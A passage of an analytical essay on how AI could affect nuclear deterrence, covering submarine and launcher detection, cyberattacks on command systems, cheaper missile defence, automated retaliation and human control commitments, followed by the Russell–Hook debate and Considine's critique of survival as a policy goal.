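AI could combine faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to find submarines. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes radar satellites that would search for the wakes submarines sometimes leave on the surface, and laser satellites that could detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Laser technology would have to improve greatly, since the airborne lasers that survey the seabed today rarely reach beyond about 70 metres. Because satellites would detect each submarine only briefly, underwater drones would have to follow it.

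A navy could make its submarines harder to track by jamming sensors, playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keeping its submarines close to home, where it can attack the drones hunting them. Fearon mentions a suggestion that submarines could patrol large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. But navies do not always adapt quickly. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, though it was never good enough to be sure of destroying them all.

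Suppose a state has $n$ submarines at sea, and an attacker has a chance $q$ of finding and destroying each one. If the submarines' fates are independent, the chance that at least one survives is

$$1-q^n$$

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance that at least one of 12 survives |
|---|---|
| 90% | 72% |
| 95% | 46% |
| 99% | 11% |
| 99.9% | 1.2% |

One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads. In the first example of deterrence, a 1 percent chance of retaliation was enough to deter an attack. To get the chance of retaliation below 1 percent, the attacker would need a better than 99.9 percent chance of finding each submarine. Smaller fleets are much more exposed. Britain normally has one submarine on patrol, which would have only a 5 percent chance of surviving an attacker that found submarines 95 percent of the time.

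However, the submarines' chances of being found may not be independent. The same propeller noise might expose them all, or a hacker might read messages that reveal all their positions. If a new method has a 95 percent chance of finding all 12 submarines and otherwise finds none, the chance that any survives is 5 percent, compared with 46 percent if each had an independent 95 percent chance of being found.

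Shared weaknesses can hurt the attacker too, because a decoy that fools its AI once may fool it repeatedly. Suppose the attacker thinks it has a 99 percent chance of finding each submarine, but sees a 10 percent chance that an unknown countermeasure has cut its odds of finding each one to 50 percent. The chance that at least one submarine survives then rises from 11 to 20 percent.

### Finding mobile launchers

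Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which they hide under netting and bridges or in tunnels. American satellites and aircraft probably collect more data on these launchers than analysts can study, so AI could help a great deal in finding them. China has displayed its launchers in parades, which provides pictures for training the software.

The speed of a strike matters because the launchers move. If 30 minutes pass between the last sighting and the arrival of a warhead, a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres. If ten minutes pass, the area shrinks to about 140 square kilometres. Pimpale notes that submarine-launched missiles on a low trajectory could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, though many bases lie further inland.

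The defender can undo some of this cheaply. Doubling a truck's speed quadruples the area the attacker has to search. Dummy trucks and netting over roads make each sighting less certain, and in a crisis the defender could shoot down satellites to create gaps in coverage. As Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out, few of these measures require advanced AI, so a state could fall far behind in AI and still hide its missiles.

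### Disrupting command systems

An attacker might instead try to block the order to retaliate. The American command network consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and command posts. AI could help hackers find flaws in such systems faster than defenders repair them. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks the most plausible way for AI to weaken command systems, and the hardest to assess from outside.

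States can keep critical equipment off computer networks and maintain several independent ways to send orders. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit. Hackers would probably need to stay inside a network for a long time, and if they were discovered, that could set off the war they were preparing for. They could not test their software on the real network.

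Even a successful cyberattack would probably only delay retaliation, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the defender restored contact with them. Even without contact, British submarine commanders could open their sealed letters of instruction from the prime minister, and Russia could activate Perimeter, its semi-automatic system for ordering a nuclear launch.

### Cheaper missile defence

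Pimpale thinks a disarming strike has been physically possible but too expensive, and that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper for the leading state. Missile defence fails Nitze's cost test if an interceptor costs 10 million dollars and a missile costs 1 million, but it would pass if AI cut the interceptor's price to 100,000 dollars while the rival's missiles still cost 1 million.

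He supports this with the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales another 21 or 22 percent. AI could do much of that work, but even if it did all of it for free, the companies' costs would fall by only about half to two-thirds. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale thinks this is possible because design and testing account for most of the price of specialised parts. A device that measures which way a satellite is facing can cost more than 100,000 dollars, although its components may cost only a few thousand.

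A tenfold cut in the cost of missile defense might still not be enough. Based on the figures for Golden Dome's space interceptors, engaging each missile would still cost about $1.7 billion, far more than the missile itself. The rival could also add decoys or bypass the shield with weapons like Russia's nuclear torpedo. Fearon suggests that a desperate state might even smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities.

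Pimpale's case is stronger when the attacker combines several of these methods, because a shield then has to stop only the warheads that survive the first strike. The table shows the average number of warheads that would land on the attacker if each of the 12 submarines carried 100.

| Chance of finding each submarine | No shield | 90 percent shield | 99 percent shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 6 | 0.6 |
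| 99% | 12 | 1.2 | 0.12 |

If an attacker could achieve the last figure, it might reasonably expect to escape retaliation, but it would also have to destroy silos and mobile launchers and prevent the victim from firing on warning.

### How sure an attacker could be

Fearon thinks no attacker could know it had reached such figures. A disarming strike would depend on thousands of steps going right the first time, and no state can rehearse it against a real enemy. AI could run better simulations, but these would still rest on assumptions about what the enemy had hidden. Fearon cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining the necessary data may be beyond any computer. Winter-Levy is less sure that the problem is unsolvable.

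Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI to locate all of China's nuclear weapons. Acting on its results would mean firing hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons. Leaders may also have moral or political reasons to hold back, as the United States did when it alone had the bomb. Pimpale replies that accurate, low-yield weapons could cut deaths in a disarming strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken those reasons.

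An attacker might also settle for less than complete success. American planners have long tried to limit the damage an enemy could do, and losing two cities is very different from losing 20. The prospect of limiting the damage would rarely tempt a leader to attack in peacetime, but in a crisis it could be a reason to strike first, as an imperfect missile defense could.

The pace of AI progress matters as much as its limits. If one state's AI improves faster than its rival can adapt, the rival may be vulnerable for months or years. The rival would see tens of thousands of interceptors going into orbit and could prepare for them, but it might not notice that better software had started to find its launchers in data the attacker already had.

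For large arsenals that combine several kinds of forces, Fearon, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better argument. Pimpale's scenario requires a long lead, much cheaper manufacturing and a rival that fails to find cheap countermeasures. All three are possible, especially if AI improves very quickly, but the attacker would need them together. His warning is more convincing for states with few weapons or only one way to deliver them.

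### Why fear of a disarming strike could be enough

Leaders will act on what they believe about AI, even if they are wrong. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that a state might attack because it feared a disarming strike, even if such a strike were technically impossible. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes the pressure to "use or lose" weapons that an enemy may soon be able to find.

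A state that fears AI could help a rival destroy its nuclear forces might plan to launch on warning, before the rival's missiles land. Suppose the yearly risk of such an attack is 0.1 percent if the state waits, and that launching on warning would cut this risk by four-fifths but add a 0.2 percent yearly risk of starting a war over a false alarm. The policy would raise the total risk from 0.1 to 0.22 percent. But if leaders overrated their rival's AI and so overestimated the risk of attack tenfold, the policy would appear to lower the total from 1 to 0.4 percent.

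| | Actual yearly risk | Risk as leaders see it |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0.1% | 1% |
| Launching on warning | 0.22% | 0.4% |

The leaders would think they had cut the risk of nuclear war by more than half, when they had more than doubled it.

Other responses have similar drawbacks. A state that lets junior commanders launch is harder to disarm but more likely to suffer an unauthorised launch. A state could also build more weapons or, as supporters of MAIM expect, sabotage its rival's AI while the gap is still small. Pimpale also considers a treaty limiting satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but thinks the leading state would have no reason to sign one. That overlooks the danger to the leading state that a frightened rival might launch by mistake.

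### Handing the decision to machines

A state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might let a machine retaliate. Goldstein and Salib imagine a system that would launch automatically unless somebody regularly sent it a coded signal to wait. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Austin Long of MIT explains that automated retaliation might appeal to a dictator who trusts neither his generals nor a successor, because the dictator could try to have an AI imitate his judgement after his death.

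Automation could also make aggressive threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, report a survey experiment with British members of parliament and the public. In the scenario, Russia invaded Estonia and threatened a nuclear attack on NATO countries that came to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible when Russia had automated it, and were more willing to back down. They may act differently in a real crisis, but the result gives an aggressor a reason to consider automating its threats.

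AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no government is likely to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because leaders of every kind want to keep that decision for themselves. If so, research on whether AI models would choose nuclear war, such as Payne's simulations, addresses the wrong danger. The argument is probably right about leaders who expect to be alive to decide. It is less reassuring about plans for retaliation after they are dead, a decision the Soviet Union partly automated.

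The United States, Britain and France committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of the use of nuclear weapons, and an American law passed in December 2024 calls for a human in the loop in nuclear decisions. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call China's commitment a valuable first step and say that nuclear uses of AI are a low priority at the Pentagon for now.

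Presidents Trump and Xi have since gone further, at least in words. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they met in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how this would work. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) adds that the nuclear powers have no agreed definition of human control and no way to hold one another to it.

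### When a human decides on an AI's advice

A president could make the final decision and still depend on AI for nearly everything he knew about the attack. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* questions whether that would be meaningful control.

AI could make warnings more reliable. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that compares a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, and systems that could recognise a faulty sensor. Long thinks the risk of false alarms added by AI is probably modest, since warning systems are already partly automated.

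Because real attacks are so rare, even a very good system can be trusted only to a limited extent. Suppose one alert in 100,000 is a real attack, and an AI confirms 99 percent of real attacks but also 0.1 percent of false alarms. Only about one in a hundred of the alerts it confirms would be real. An officer who knew that the AI was right 99.9 percent of the time might easily conclude that a confirmed alert was almost certainly real. Petrov might have found it harder to report a false alarm in 1983 if a trusted AI had confirmed the alert.

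Missing data could also distort the advice. Zatsepina notes in *Waltzing into uncertainty* (2026) that governments have kept many details of past nuclear crises secret, so an AI would learn from an incomplete record without identifying what was missing. The AI might also misread a rival whose idea of deterrence differs from that of the AI's designers. Russian strategists, for example, put more weight on coercion and early escalation than Western ones do.

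Time pressure makes all these errors harder to catch. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to assess an incoming attack. AI Frontiers warns that manoeuvring hypersonic weapons, which sensors may detect much later, could leave them less than ten minutes. AI might recover some of that time by analysing data faster, but a government could also use that speed to justify launching sooner. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) adds that AI could give leaders more information than they can absorb.

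Kimball wants the nuclear powers to build automatic "firebreaks" into their command systems to block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. He also wants them to stop planning for prompt retaliation. A state with secure submarines would lose little by waiting because, as Waltz argued, it does not need to act on an uncertain warning.

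## Whose survival counts, and whether survival should come first

Survival-based frameworks assume that both rivals value survival above everything else, but leaders have sometimes put a cause first. In October 1962 Fidel Castro urged the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to launch a nuclear attack on the United States if American forces invaded Cuba. Thirty years later he told Robert McNamara that he had expected Cuba to be destroyed. Leaders who put survival first may be protecting their own rule, their state, their people or humanity, and a choice that protects one can endanger the others.

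### One decision, four kinds of survival

Suppose a nuclear-armed state is losing a war over a border province. If its leader gives up the province, he will probably fall from power. He could instead threaten nuclear war. The threat has a 70 percent chance of making the enemy back down and a 30 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, which would end his rule and the state, kill half the citizens, and carry a 1 in 100 risk of ending humanity. The table shows the chances of survival for the leader's rule, the state, its citizens, and humanity.

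| | Giving up the province | Threatening nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| The leader's rule | 10% | 70% |
| The state | 95% | 70% |
| An average citizen | Nearly 100% | 85% |
| Humanity | Nearly 100% | 99.7% |

Only the leader gains from the threat, though he might sincerely tell the public that the nation's survival is at stake. In *Has Man a Future?*, Bertrand Russell (1961) did not doubt that Hitler in his last days would have preferred the end of mankind to surrendering. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own bridges, factories and supplies, but his armaments minister and many local officials obstructed the order. A leader with nuclear weapons would need far fewer people to carry out his orders.

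A government that faithfully serves its state can still endanger everyone else. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes such a case, in which a government gives AI more control over weapons, accepting a 10 percent risk of human extinction rather than a 99 percent chance of losing a war.

If the new weapons would otherwise guarantee victory, the government should refuse them only if it thinks extinction is more than 9.9 times as bad as defeat. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people. Even if defeat killed every American, extinction would kill about 24 times as many people, so someone who counted all lives equally would accept defeat. Someone making the same calculation for China or India, which each have about a sixth of the world's people, would take the risk unless they also counted future generations. But defeat very rarely kills a whole population, which makes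 the gamble much harder to justify for any country.

The enemy would probably respond. If both sides took the gamble and the risks were independent, the chance of extinction would be 19 percent, and neither side could count on victory any longer.

### Russell and Hook on surrender

In 1958 Russell and the American philosopher Sidney Hook debated in the magazine *The New Leader* whether surrender to communism would be better than nuclear war. Russell was a leading campaigner for nuclear disarmament, and Hook, a former Marxist, was a prominent anti-communist. Both hoped the West would never face the choice.

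Russell's best argument was that humanity could recover from tyranny but not from extinction. Even if communism was as bad as its worst enemies claimed, he argued, later generations might improve it, as people had reformed or overthrown many tyrannies before. He also doubted that a nuclear war could save liberty. At best, he thought, the survivors would live under harsh governments that rationed every necessity.

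He added that a country's right to defend its form of government does not include a right to kill millions of people in India or Africa who want no part in the quarrel. The Harvard Crimson's *Distinguished Dissenter* quotes a similar passage from his 1959 book on nuclear war. He wrote that people who would rather have no world than a communist one should question their right to inflict "the death penalty" on everyone who disagrees.

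Hook (1962), writing in the magazine symposium *The Cold War and the West*, thought the Cold War was about the freedom to say no to tyranny. His strongest reply to Russell was that surrender might be permanent. A communist government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered rebels. People who had surrendered to avoid nuclear war would then have the same reason to hand the rebels over.

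Hook did not think surrender would guarantee survival either. He thought the Soviet Union and China might fight each other once China had nuclear weapons, leaving the West "both Red and Dead". Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, though neither side used nuclear weapons. Hook also argued that the West would invite aggression if it were known to prefer surrender, and that being prepared to fight would prevent it.

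Much of the dispute depends on how long a tyranny would last. Let a year of free life be worth 1 and a year under tyranny $v$. If humanity would otherwise live for $T$ more years, and surrender would bring $L$ years of tyranny, then resistance is worth a risk of extinction of up to

$$\frac{(1-v)L}{T}$$

provided that it would otherwise preserve freedom. Suppose $v$ is 0.4. If humanity has 1,000 years ahead of it and the tyranny would last 100, the limit is 6 percent. If the tyranny would last all 1,000 years, the limit is 60 percent. But if humanity has a million years ahead, a century of tyranny would justify a risk of only 0.006 percent.

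The Soviet Union fell after about seven decades, which supports Russell's view. But it fell while freer and richer countries existed outside it, and Hook had predicted that their example would unsettle its people. No tyranny has ever ruled the whole world, so nobody knows how long one would last. Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument for leading the AI race rests on a similar fear, that superintelligence could make a dictatorship permanent.

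Hook also called it dogmatic to predict that a nuclear war would destroy all life. He was right, and his point weakens Russell's argument about extinction. It does little against the argument about neutral countries, because smoke from a nuclear war could starve people far from the fighting even if humanity survived. Hook could answer that a West prepared to fight made war less likely and so protected the neutrals too, but that answer depends on deterrence working.

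Hook also imagined the people who had died fighting Hitler asking why they had been expected to die resisting evils that others now found tolerable. Russell had supported that war, so it was a fair question for him. He could reply that the Allies in 1939 were not risking the destruction of countries that had stayed out of the war.

Another contributor to *The Cold War and the West* rejected both "better red than dead" and "better dead than red" while other courses remained open. Hook largely agreed, because he expected the balance of terror to last until both sides could disarm under controls. The hypothetical choice still mattered because what a state would do as a last resort affects how far its rival dares to go.

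### Considine's criticism of survival as a goal

Russell and Hook disagreed about what survival was worth, but Considine argues that supporters of deterrence and supporters of disarmament have never agreed on what survival means. As a result, she says, they keep repeating the same debate, and governments can use "survival" to justify anything up to total nuclear war. Even the treaty banning nuclear weapons lets a member withdraw if extraordinary events endanger its "supreme interests".

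She thinks the focus on a future apocalypse hides the people whom nuclear weapons have already harmed, and for whom survival is an everyday problem. Governments have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, yet people commonly say that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki. American tests in the Pacific between 1946 and 1958 had the combined explosive power of 1.6 Hiroshima bombs a day for 12 years. Uranium mining and weapons production have harmed other communities.

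Considine also asks whose survival strategists have in mind. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, compared the superpowers to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. Considine replies that there was no bottle, because a nuclear war would have killed people far beyond both countries. Appeals to "humanity" include more people, but they can suggest that everyone faces the same danger, although some have suffered far more than others.

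When strategists discuss survivability, they usually mean the survivability of missiles, submarines and bombers. Considine draws on Carol Cohn, who studied American nuclear strategists in the 1980s and concluded that their language was about protecting weapons rather than people. Some strategists did insist that protecting people came first, but Considine says they then accepted vast numbers of deaths as long as enough weapons survived to retaliate. A defender of deterrence can answer that secure weapons protect people by removing the reason to strike first. This is a good answer while deterrence holds, but it no longer applies once a war has begun.

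Considine does not propose a goal to replace survival. She doubts that politics can easily step outside the idea, and asks scholars to examine how it shapes nuclear policy so that people can challenge some of its effects. This gives little guidance to a government deciding whether to keep its missiles on alert. But a government could act on her criticism by counting the harm its weapons do in peacetime and by saying exactly whose survival a policy is meant to protect.

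### States that accepted decline

Several great powers have given up an empire, their primacy or even their existence without a major war against a rival. If states always fought to stay on top, a survival-based agreement would have little chance whenever one rival was losing ground. Still, the political scientist Graham Allison examined 16 cases over 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a leading one, and counted 12 wars.

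The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991 despite having tens of thousands of nuclear weapons. The weapons were of little use because the threat came from its own republics, which wanted to leave. Some leaders gained from the break-up. Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic, became the ruler of an independent country that kept the Soviet seat on the UN Security Council. Others tried to save the union by force. Soviet troops killed more than a dozen civilians in Lithuania in January 1991, and hardliners attempted a coup that August. Russia's later invasion of Ukraine suggests that a state may accept a loss for a time and then try to reverse it.

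Britain, France and the Netherlands gave up most of their overseas empires after 1945. They often fought to keep their colonies first, as France did in Indochina and Algeria and the Netherlands did in Indonesia. France tested its first nuclear weapon in the Algerian desert in 1960 and still conceded Algerian independence two years later, but losing a colony did not threaten the survival of France itself.

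Britain also accepted that the United States had replaced it as the leading power. The two countries were democracies and had been allies in both world wars, so American primacy was more of a protection to Britain than a danger. Britain did not have much choice, either. In 1956, American financial pressure helped force it to abandon its invasion of Egypt.

The United States showed restraint from a stronger position. It had the only atomic bombs until 1949 but never attacked the Soviet Union to stop it from building its own. However, the early American arsenal was small, and a war would have left Western Europe exposed to the Soviet army.

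Some states have resisted even when submission offered better odds of physical survival. In August 1914 Belgium refused to let the German army through, although it had little hope of stopping an invasion. Considine cites scholars who think states will sometimes protect their identity even when doing so makes them less physically secure.

These cases are good evidence that great powers do not always fight to stay first, but much weaker evidence about what a state will do if it expects a rival to conquer it. A state that fell behind in AI might accept second place, as Britain did, if its nuclear forces still protected it, but no great power has faced a rival whose technology could soon take that protection away.

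### If survival outweighed everything else

If humanity's survival took absolute priority over every other aim, governments would have to adopt any policy that cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion, even if it ended free elections everywhere or halved everyone's income. That cut would save, on average, about eight of the people alive today. Governments could save far more people by spending a small part of the lost income on medicine.

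The sacrifices would also never end, because there would always be another small risk to remove. In *The Cold War and the West*, one contributor mocked the idea that the West could close parts of its "museum of values" until it had secured its survival. The contributor noted that the Russians also promised freedom once they had defeated capitalism.

Giving survival absolute priority could even justify a war of conquest. Suppose rivalry between nuclear powers carries a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction, and one state could end the rivalry by conquering all the others, at a one-time risk of 5 percent. After about 51 years, the cumulative risk from continued rivalry would exceed the risk from conquest. Someone who put the survival of the species above everything else would have to support the war, however many people it killed.

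Russell came fairly close to this reasoning in the late 1940s, when he thought the West should be prepared to threaten the Soviet Union with war to put atomic weapons under international control. He later explained that he had wanted to prevent a war in which both sides could cause a worldwide disaster. Perkins (1994) distinguishes this conditional policy from calling for an attack, since Russell hoped the threat would be enough. But if the Soviet Union had refused, the West would have had to start a war or back down. Hook, who was more willing than Russell to risk nuclear war in defence, rejected preventive war altogether.

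The case for conquest depends on very optimistic assumptions. The conqueror would still be imperfect, and rebellions or accidents could lead to disaster. If conquest only halved the yearly risk, it would take about 103 years to make up for the initial 5 percent risk. Other states would also have a reason to strike first if they expected an attack. The Palme Commission's idea of joint survival rules out conquest because it requires the rival to be secure too.

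Survival can still matter a great deal without having absolute priority, because people need to be alive to enjoy anything else. Considine quotes the sociologist Bill McSweeney, who considered this kind of priority "uninteresting". Food and air are also preconditions for everything people value, but nobody thinks governments should pursue them without limit. Ken Booth, another scholar Considine discusses, distinguishes survival from security, writing that "survival is being alive; security is living".

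One way to weigh survival against quality of life is to multiply the chance of survival by how good life would be. A policy that raised the chance of surviving a century from 90 to 95 percent would justify giving up about 5 percent of what makes life good during that century. A one-in-a-billion improvement would justify giving up almost nothing. By the same calculation, even certain survival has no value if life is not worth living.

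This approach can still require large sacrifices for survival if it counts the distant future. Suppose humanity could last another million years. A century of dictatorship that halved the value of life would then be as bad as losing 50 good years, while cutting extinction risk by 0.01 percentage points would save 100 on average. A would-be dictator could easily claim to have reduced the risk by that much, and nobody could measure whether it was true.

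A firmer safeguard is to limit what governments may do to people, whatever the expected benefit. Russell's argument about neutral countries depends on such a limit. If a state may not kill people in India to preserve its own form of government, it is hard to see why it should be allowed to conquer them because it believes this would make humanity safer.
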